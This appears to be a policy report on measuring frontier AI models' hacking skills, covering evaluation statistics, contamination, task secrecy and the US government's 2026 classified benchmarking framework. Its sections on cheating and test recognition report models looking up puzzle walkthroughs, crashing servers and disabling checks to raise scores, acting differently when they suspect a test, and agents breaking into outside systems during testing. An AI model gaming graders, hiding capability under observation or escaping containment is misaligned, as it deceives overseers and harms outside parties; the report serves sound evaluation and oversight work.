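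A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable with so few attempts. For 12 successes in 12 attempts, it gives 100% with no margin of error, even though another attempt could fail.

| Result | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
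| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for three and six successes overlap a lot. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. So the range results can't establish that the newer checkpoint was better than GPT-5.5 at finishing The Last Ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 attempts with each model. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 42 attempts would cost about $7,000, although other models may be much more expensive to run.

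Some differences are large enough to show in a few attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. Even with only five attempts, the interval for its success rate would run from 0% to about 43%, well below the interval for either Astra model. AISI can confidently rank Sol below both Astra models, but it can't rank those two by success rate and has to compare their speed and cost instead.

All these intervals assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts don't affect one another. They also don't account for faults that every attempt shares, such as the router error on Zero Energy.

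### One success in five, or five in five

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, because the chance of five failures is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Testers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
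|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

The choice of measure can make the same two models look similar or very different. If one model succeeds in 30% of attempts and another in 60%, the second succeeds twice as often. But their chances of succeeding at least once in five attempts are 83% and 99%, which makes them look much closer. A ranking therefore needs the same number of attempts for every model. The scoring method also matters. ExploitBench counts the best of three attempts, so its scores aren't comparable with those that average three.

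Two models with the same average score can also differ in how much their results vary on each task. Suppose one model always solves the same three puzzles out of ten and never the others, while a second has a 30% chance on each puzzle. Both average 30%, but after five attempts at each puzzle, the first will still have solved three and the second about eight. The second is more useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Researchers at Princeton University make a similar distinction and want testers to report how much results vary on each task. They ran 14 frontier models five times per task and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly. They didn't test hacking skill, so cyber testers should measure this variation in their own tests.

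The right measure depends on how well the victim detects attacks. The chance of at least one success in several attempts is a fair measure of the danger to a company that doesn't notice failed attacks. If the company has a good security team, the success rate per attempt is more informative, because an attacker who fails the first time may not get a second chance.

### Starting the run

The Network advises testers to begin with a small trial run and check that the software is saving everything before they spend the full budget. They should keep the complete record of each attempt, including every command and reply, along with the model version and settings, because without these nobody can later work out why a score was odd.

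AI models reached outside systems during cyber tests in 2026, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions breaches at companies. Test designs now include isolation as a result. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. One is to confirm that agents are contained before letting them resume work, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

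Testers should also decide beforehand which attempts to exclude, because once they see a disappointing score they may find it easy to blame the equipment. AISI left out the GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault had cut short, which seems fair. Counting it as a failure would have changed the interval from 74–100% to about 65–99%.

### Models that cheat

NIST explains in its study of cheating that tests of agents are especially vulnerable because an agent can run its own code, which gives it many ways to get a high score without doing the task. NIST sorts the cases CAISI found in its own records into solution contamination, where a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring.

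NIST's test records showed models cheating both by looking up answers and by bypassing the intended task. Some models used the internet to find walkthroughs for capture-the-flag puzzles. Others crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On coding tests, models looked up newer versions of the software they were meant to repair, or switched off the checks that would have caught a bad answer. All of this can raise a score, and reviewers can't detect it from the score alone.

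Britain's AISI found the same problem when it tested five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks. All five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. Attempts to cheat don't always work, so this figure doesn't measure how much cheating inflated the model's score.

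AISI counted shortcuts and workarounds as well as forbidden actions. Counting shortcuts and workarounds makes sense for a puzzle with one intended solution, but would make less sense on Zero Energy, which has no intended solution. Looking up the answer to a published puzzle should never count as a success, because a real company's network has no walkthrough.

Reading every record would take too long, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 2% of its attempts and a tester reads 50 of them at random, the tester has a 36% chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI therefore had other language models read the records. NIST gave these models a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what did and didn't count, and a general category for any new kind of cheating.

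AI reviewers make mistakes, so the Network recommends checking a sample of their verdicts against human judgement. Testers who find cheating can close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. If they can't, they should report the score with and without the suspect attempts. Switching off internet access prevents many cases of cheating but makes the attack less realistic.

### Models that recognise a test

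A model may behave differently when something in its instructions or surroundings suggests that it is being tested. Cyber ranges contain many such clues, including companies with no real users and machines whose files all date from the same day. A model that holds back because it suspects a test gets a falsely low score. A model might also attack more freely because it assumes that nobody will get hurt, which would lead a government to overestimate how often the model attacks without being asked.

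Testers can search the records for remarks by the model that it is probably being tested. The Network wants them to report such remarks with the score and discuss how they might have affected it. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so finding no such remarks is only weak evidence that it did not. Researchers are still working out how to measure this unstated recognition.

More realistic targets would help, and so would running some tasks twice, once with the obvious clues and once without. A large difference between the two scores would be good evidence that the first was unreliable. Similar scores would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised both versions.

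### From attempts to a score

A program can grade most cyber tasks, but some, like ExploitGym's, also need a second AI model as a judge. The NFHA letter, which discusses tests of housing recommendations, reports that a test can break when a company withdraws the model used as the judge. It also reports that people had to read the raw data because automatic scoring had missed both faulty prompts and made-up answers. A government that wants to compare models over several years should keep a copy of its judging model, or use a program wherever that is enough.

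Testers can use the score on a set of tasks to estimate how well the model does on exactly those tasks or how well it would do on similar tasks in general. NIST says in another publication, AI 800-3, that the two estimates need different calculations, according to Executive Gov. More attempts at the same tasks improve the first estimate, but the second also requires more tasks.

AI 800-3 recommends a family of statistical models (generalized linear mixed models) that can estimate both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model. NIST tried them on 22 frontier models and found that in many cases they gave a more precise margin of error than current techniques. The three benchmarks it used don't test hacking, and the method needs many tasks to work well.

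A range is a single task in this sense. GPT-6.2 Astra's interval of 76% to 100% applies only to Zero Energy, with its particular machines and settings. A thousand runs without a failure would shrink the interval to almost nothing, but AISI would still have tested the model on only one network.

### Time horizons

The percentage of tasks solved becomes useless once models solve nearly all of them, and it means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. From its tests, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if it could use 2.5 million tokens and the tasks were similar to AISI's.

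The 16 minutes is how long the expert takes, and the model may be faster or slower. If an attack needed five such tasks in a row, a model with an 80% success rate on each would complete all five only about 33% of the time.

To calculate a horizon, AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each narrow task. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Repeating this for the best models of each period gives a trend, which AISI expresses as a doubling time:

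Growth in a year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Leaving out any single model would put the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 a year.

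In May AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. At a doubling every 4.7 months, a time horizon takes about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Less than eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

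AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend, and its tests weren't well suited to answering that. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI has timed few people on the six longest tasks. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon, but the limit also makes the models look weaker than they are.

Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's time horizons for software work. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that the time horizon for attack skills had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Measured from 2019, the doubling time was 9.8 months. The starting date alone can change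 a doubling time substantially, so a minister who hears one should ask which years it covers.

Lyptus estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, but at 50% reliability and with two million tokens. A model's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon because models do better on shorter tasks. Comparing the three hours with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes therefore doesn't show how much models improved.

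### Reporting the result

AISI's sentence about Sonnet 4.5 is a good pattern for a report because it gives the reliability, budget and kind of task along with the number. A full report would add the model version, safeguards, scaffold, number of attempts and margin of error. It should also describe how the testers looked for cheating, as NIST asks, because if a report doesn't mention cheating, the testers may simply not have checked for it.

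AI 800-2 describes publishing the records of each attempt as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to treat it as a condition for any serious safety evaluation. Their argument is good for customer-service agents, which they tested, but in cybersecurity the records of successful attempts contain working attacks and the answers to the tasks. A government could instead publish one line for each attempt, with the outcome, the tokens used, the reason it ended and whether a reviewer suspected cheating. Outsiders could then recalculate the averages and intervals but would have to trust the government about what happened in each attempt.

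## Keeping the tasks public, withheld or classified

Readers learn little from a list of outcomes and token counts if they haven't seen the tasks. Publishing the tasks lets outsiders look for mistakes and try the test on other models, but it also exposes the test to contamination and gives attackers practice material. Keeping the tasks hidden delays contamination, but outsiders then have to take the results on trust.

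The router error in Zero Energy illustrates the drawbacks of secrecy. The public knows about it only because AISI disclosed it, and outside experts with a copy of the range might have found it before the test.

### How contamination inflates a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally hard tasks, and a model can solve 40% of such tasks when they weren't in its training data. Thirty of the benchmark's tasks were in its training data along with their solutions, and it solves 90% of those.

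Score = c × q + (1 − c) × p = 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%

Here c is the share of tasks that leaked, q is the model's success rate on leaked tasks, and p is its success rate on unseen ones. Contamination has added 15 points to the model's score. A rival model that solves 50% of unseen tasks and had none of these tasks in its training data would score 50% and rank lower, despite being better at hacking.

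Testers can look for this by writing a second, equally hard set of tasks and comparing the scores. With 100 tasks in each set, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so they would only just detect a 15-point gap. With 40 tasks in each set, the number in Cybench, the margin is about 22 points and they could easily miss the same gap.

After OpenAI replaced the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench with newer ones, Astra and Sol scored far lower. Contamination probably explains much of the drop, but the new vulnerabilities may also have been harder.

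Secrecy alone wouldn't have protected ExploitBench, because it used flaws in Chrome's public code that anyone could read about once Google had repaired them. To keep a hidden test unfamiliar to models, a government has to use very recent flaws or plant its own.

In a cyber test, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger is also risky, because officials who act on several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

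### Publishing the tools and some of the tasks

A government can publish the software that runs a test and withhold the tasks. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone to use free of charge. A test writer supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" (the prompts and scaffold that the model works with) and a scorer that checks the result. Inspect logs each attempt and can run the model's commands in an isolated environment. Because the parts are separate, a tester can change the model without changing anything else.

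The Inspect Cyber extension is for tests in which a model attacks computer systems. The test's developer describes each task in a configuration file and can add variants of it. For the gardening club website, one variant might give the model only the address, while another adds a hint about the treasurer's diary. If the model succeeds only with the hint, it can exploit the flaw but has trouble finding it.

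Shared software makes it easier for two governments to compare results even if neither shows the other its tasks. Outsiders can also check the code for faults, such as a setting that cuts off a page before the flag. The main risk is publishing a very good attack scaffold. The one that improved the results of Booz Allen's 15th-ranked model could presumably do the same for a criminal's model, so a plain scaffold is much safer to release.

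Published tasks are useful too. UK AISI supports a public collection of tests written for Inspect, which includes Cybench. A new team can use these tests to learn how to run evaluations or to check that its scaffold works, and contamination hardly matters for either purpose. Tasks built on vulnerabilities that everyone has patched also give attackers little help. A task that uses an unpatched vulnerability should stay secret, at least until the patch is released.

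To reduce contamination, authors can put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in every published file. Model developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. This works only if developers make the effort, and it doesn't catch a blog post that explains the solution without copying the string.

A government can also publish part of a test and hold back the rest. Outsiders could judge the quality of the published tasks, and a model that did much better on them than on the hidden ones would probably have seen them in training. Testers can learn very little from this comparison unless the hidden tasks resemble the published ones.

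### NIST's sequestered tests

In July 2026 NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests submitted models on hidden tasks. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none is about cybersecurity, according to the programme's home page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The programme is relevant to cyber benchmarks because NIST has written down how a neutral examiner can keep test data secret and still publish scores.

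NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, and NIST measures how well leading models do the task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. Both must accept a participation agreement and the programme's rules. NIST protects what they submit as "controlled unclassified information", a category for unclassified material with legal limits on who can handle it.

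NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, task, score and margin of error. Developers therefore won't be able to keep a bad result private, as they can with their own tests. That should make the leaderboard more useful to the public, but it may discourage companies that expect to do badly from taking part.

The programme is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model. NIST wants to expand it to hundreds of tasks over four phases but has not fixed any dates. NIST warns that scores on the current tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones, and that a result isn't an endorsement.

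A cyber version would be harder to run, because a model that attacks a network needs tools, many hours and an environment it can't escape from, whereas one that analyses an image only has to return an answer. NIST tests submitted models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a queue of attacks that each took 15 hours would move slowly.

Keeping the tasks secret is also difficult, because most frontier models run on computers that the developer or its cloud supplier controls. A tester has to send the tasks to those computers, and the developer could keep a copy. A government can ask the developer to promise not to store the tasks, or it can run the model on government computers, which requires the developer to hand over the model, its most valuable property.

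Scores also leak a little information. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a 100-task test, and each version can solve 50% of tasks of that kind. If luck affects each version independently, the best one will score about 59% on average. If the developer publishes only that score, it will overstate the model's ability by about nine points. Limiting the number of submissions or publishing every score prevents this.

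### DualChem as a model for joint work

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, is another precedent. FedScoop reports that Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts put together the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale says it could repeat the process in any field officials care about.

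The models Scale tested got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%, so the test can still measure progress. Scale also looked at whether models recognised that a question could have a harmful use. They often did, but usually answered anyway. A cyber benchmark should likewise measure a model's ability separately from its willingness to answer.

Joint development would save a government with few specialists a lot of work, but a company would then hold a copy of the tasks. For a set of questions, officials could reduce the resulting risk by adding some of their own that the company never sees. Doing the same for cyber ranges would be much more expensive.

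### What section 3(a) of the order requires

Classification is the strongest protection officials can give the tasks. One reason to use it is that an adversary who saw what the agencies consider difficult would learn something about the agencies' own skills.

Classified tasks can't go to an ordinary commercial server. The NSA is discussing access to models with developers, and ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* mentions both company-hosted services and copies of a model inside a government-controlled environment. A classified benchmark presumably needs such a copy, or company servers that the government has approved for classified information.

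Executive Order 14409 assigns the benchmark to the Treasury, the defence department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA). Section 3(a) gave them 60 days from 2 June 2026 to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model".

The next sentence of the order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, but it is unclear which determination this means. The previous sentence uses "determine" only for the threshold. On a literal reading, the director sets the threshold, and nobody in particular decides about individual models.

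Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, take the sentence to mean that the director decides which models are covered after the group of agencies sets the threshold. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.) This reading fits better with section 3(b), which lets developers ask the government whether a model meets the designation. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director both sets the threshold and decides which models are covered. The difference matters to developers because an official with both powers could move the threshold to include or exclude a particular model.

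The agencies are to share their assessments "as appropriate", which could mean a full list of a model's strengths or a single yes or no. Developers can't use the order to demand more, because its last section says it creates no right enforceable in court. Outside researchers could also get results, but they would need clearances for anything still classified.

Section 3(a) covers only cyber skills. Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, wants designations to also reflect biological and chemical risks and how much a model can speed up AI research. O'Brien wants the NSA to include models that a company uses internally and never plans to release. His proposal seems sensible for a cyber benchmark, since AI agents from OpenAI's internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

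### Setting the threshold

Officials who set a threshold have to decide which skill worries them, find tasks that measure it and choose a pass mark. Suppose a model should be covered if it can solve at least half of all tasks of a certain kind, but officials have only 100 such tasks and the model gets one attempt at each. Luck will then affect the result.

| Tasks a model must solve to be covered | Chance of missing a model that can solve 55% of all such tasks | Chance of wrongly designating a model that can solve 45% |
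|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 45 of 100 | 2% | 54% |

Lowering the pass mark by five tasks nearly eliminates missed designations, but the weaker model is then more likely than not to be covered by mistake. More tasks would reduce both errors. With a fixed number of tasks, officials have to decide which error is worse:

Designate the model if P > F / (M + F)

Whether officials should designate a model depends on the probability that it really is above the line, the harm from missing such a model, and the harm from a false designation. If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false designation, officials should designate any model with more than a 10% chance of being above the line. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but any pass mark assumes some ratio between them.

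If officials miss a model, its developer may release it before hospitals, banks and software makers have had time to prepare. Officials may also lose the chance to use the model early to repair their own systems. The harm is greatest when the model is much better than its predecessors, but officials are also least likely to miss such a model, unless poor elicitation or refusals have lowered its benchmark score.

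A false designation can delay a product, keep it from customers who would have used it for defence, and take up reviewers' time. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* warns that an overly broad definition could overwhelm agencies that have already lost staff to budget cuts. A team that needed 30 days for each model could review only about 12 a year. In a voluntary scheme, developers might also stop submitting models if they thought the government designated too many.

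A threshold also gets out of date. If it stays fixed, every new frontier model will soon exceed it, much as both Astra models solved a range that Sol couldn't. If officials keep raising it to cover only the best models, a model that counted as dangerous in June could escape review in December, although attackers could do just as much harm with it. The order requires the agencies to "maintain" the process but doesn't specify which approach to take. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the framework applies to proprietary models with "state-of-the-art" cyber skills, which suggests a moving threshold.

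### What has come out since August 2026

By early December 2026 the government hadn't publicly named any model as covered. Developers have confirmed taking part in reviews, but that is weaker evidence that a model is covered. OpenAI submitted Astra, but the "Critical" cyber rating that NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* mentions is the company's own and doesn't show what the NSA decided. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also went through the voluntary process, as Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports, and went first to a small group of cyber defenders. A covered model might well be released that way, but Google could have chosen to do the same with a model that wasn't covered.

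The best evidence comes from a lawsuit that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed against four government bodies on 1 September to obtain the text of the framework and related records. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records and would release none. It did supply a list with a short description of each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises that list.

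One of the records is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies about which partners could use "a covered model" before its release. The government therefore seems to have treated at least one model as covered. But the list doesn't name the model, and officials may have used the phrase loosely, without a formal decision by the NSA.

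The dates are puzzling because the first of those messages is from 25 June, 23 days after the president signed the order and more than five weeks before the date on the framework. The benchmark may have been ready very early, or officials may have called a model "covered" without it. Or perhaps nobody used that word in June, and the office added it when it wrote the list in October.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an informal process in those weeks, with no published criteria. During that process, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. Some of the June messages may be about that model, but this is a guess.

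The government's reasons for secrecy also seem to have changed. In September TecnoAndroid reported that only parts of the process, such as the benchmark, were classified. The framework was not, though a spokesperson said this didn't mean everyone would get to see it. In October the government withheld the framework, partly under an exemption for classified national security information, and said it couldn't release even part of any record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

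Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. It apparently doesn't stop every developer, since UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November before its release, but nobody outside the process knows whether the framework covered that model.

### One agency as author and judge

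Mingyan Liu's main objection, in her article for the Federation of American Scientists, is that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch the NSA's mistakes. The NSA will both set and apply the threshold, so it may never find out if the threshold is poor. The director must consult CISA and two White House advisers, who might notice an odd decision, but they also work for the president and helped design the process.

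Liu wants federally funded centres to act as assessors, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. She bases her proposal on FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. Independent assessors examine each service, and officials then decide whether to authorise it.

An extra assessor would add time and expense to a review that may last only 30 days. Liu replies that the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, which addresses the expense better than the delay. To save time, a centre could check the process between reviews. The NSA could give it the records of ten past models with the names removed, and the centre could decide which ones should have been covered. If it disagreed with the NSA about several, the threshold would probably be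 too vague or the NSA would be applying it inconsistently.

Bearman makes a different argument for outside evaluators. He doubts that government staff can keep up with the number of new models, and he notes that outside testers have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies give them. Limited staff capacity seems a stronger reason for outside help than distrust of the NSA, because it applies even if the agency is entirely fair.

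### How much has to be secret

Campus Technology points out that customers, smaller developers and researchers can't tell whether the government treats similar models alike. If the NSA covered one company's model and not a rival's, the reason could be a real difference in the models' skill or a political preference. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that the administration hasn't earned the benefit of the doubt, since it has retaliated against AI companies before.

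The best reason for secrecy, which Campus Technology also gives, is that attackers could learn from a detailed benchmark. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a milder defence, arguing that the science of AI safety is too young for officials to have much of a standard to hide, and that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. That may be true, but it is a poor argument for hiding the framework, because if the standard is still crude, outside experts could help improve it.

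There is a strong case for keeping the tasks secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the rules secret. De Mooy compares the review with export controls on encryption, under which the government published the key length that triggered a restriction but kept its own methods secret. She wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that lead to a designation, the standard of evidence and the steps in the decision. OpenAI already publishes the definition of its "Critical" level, which seems unlikely to help criminals.

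De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. The comparison with encryption doesn't work as well here, because engineers choose a key's length but can't choose a model's hacking score, or know it until they test the model.

Computing power is easier to predict. Earlier American rules set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, and the EU's AI Act sets one of 10²⁵. De Mooy accepts that this is only a rough screen, because a developer can stay just below the threshold or add a dangerous skill later with little extra computing. She would use it to decide which models to examine and base the final decision on tests of what they can do.

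De Mooy asks the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. She would also require a summary for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction. If the agencies failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would hear about it. The process would eventually expire unless Congress renewed it. Yearly totals would reveal very little about the tasks. But if the government reviewed only three or four models a year, readers could probably work out which ones, and some developers might object.

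The order doesn't require a report to Congress on the benchmark. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it would classify models, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, so the need to keep the tasks from attackers doesn't justify denying them an answer.

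Congress may soon press harder. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. The chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

Publication has become rarer since the order. De Mooy cites reports that, within days of the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI still came out in July, so any ban either had exceptions or took effect slowly. Officials may also be more willing to publish scores for a Chinese model than for American ones.

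The same agencies have shown that they can publish a conclusion without the sensitive details. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said that American developers' latest models had made discoveries that affect some of the encryption now in use. They judged there was no immediate, widespread threat and didn't say which systems were affected, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. A similar statement about a covered model could give its name, the dates of the review and the decision without describing any tasks.

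## Getting developers to take part when nothing obliges them

The NSA can assess an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't require any developer to do so. The UK doesn't require it either. Both governments rely on companies to volunteer their most valuable products, often with the safeguards removed.

### What the order lets a developer do

In section 3(b) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, the president told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, which get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

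The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. If a developer plans to release a model to 20 banks and software companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order doesn't specify how long the partners' head start should last.

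Officials presumably have to test a model to find out whether it counts as a covered model, so the developer has to give them some access before it knows the answer. The order requires protections for trade secrets and against leaks when a developer provides a covered model, but doesn't mention them for this earlier test. The framework may add them, but a careful developer would still want them in writing before the first test.

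Section 3(c) bars the use of section 3 to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, so a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in the order. But section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### The framework of August 2026

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to Stanciuc. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had reviewed a draft and proposed no specific changes (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to join White House AI security meeting*).

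OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Those specialists work at CAISI, which had tested OpenAI's models under an agreement since 2024. A company might well prefer a familiar civilian examiner to an intelligence agency with secret criteria.

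Officials discussed the framework with the industry on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta attended, according to TAG24's *Trump administration to review "closed" AI models before release*. The companies learned that the framework wouldn't cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

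Chinese developers would probably have declined to submit models to the NSA anyway, so the government loses little by exempting them. It loses more by exempting American open-weight models. Once those are released, officials can test them without the developer's permission, but by then attackers can download them too, and nobody can recall the copies.

By early December, neither the government nor the companies had published a list of participants. Companies may not have to sign anything, since they could take part by submitting a model. The public knows about OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but other developers may have submitted models without announcing it.

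On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. They didn't agree to give the government any models. The accord also has no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out.

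When the signatories met officials again on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has settled the standards it will be audited against.

In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. The article notes that the companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. The best role for government testing is probably to compare rival models, which an auditor with access to only one company's models can't do.

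### The agreements with NIST's centre

Developers had another way to submit models long before the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as the centre was then called. The institute got access to new models before and after release and was to suggest safety improvements in return, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Such memorandums usually record intentions rather than enforceable duties, so either company could probably have withdrawn without breaking the law.

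CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to match the AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes CAISI as lacking permanent legal standing. A company that signs with it therefore can't be sure the same centre will be handling its secrets in a few years.

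NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. It also says that evaluators from other agencies can take part and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The NSA could therefore have joined a classified test of a commercial model before the June order.

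By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total is hard to interpret, because some evaluations may have covered biology or chemistry and the centre may have evaluated the same model several times. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that officials did not say which models they had tested or what had changed in the renegotiated agreements. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. When a company signs an agreement, the public therefore learns that CAISI may test its models, but not which models it tested or how they performed.

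*US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) reports that in late June Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement and was still negotiating with the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware had overlooked Meta when it reported in May that every major American frontier developer was taking part.

### Access for the UK's institute

The UK cannot require companies to supply frontier models, but some began doing so before the first American agreements. Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and UK AISI shared the results with its American counterpart. By November 2026, OpenAI was letting UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release with the model's cyber safeguards turned off.

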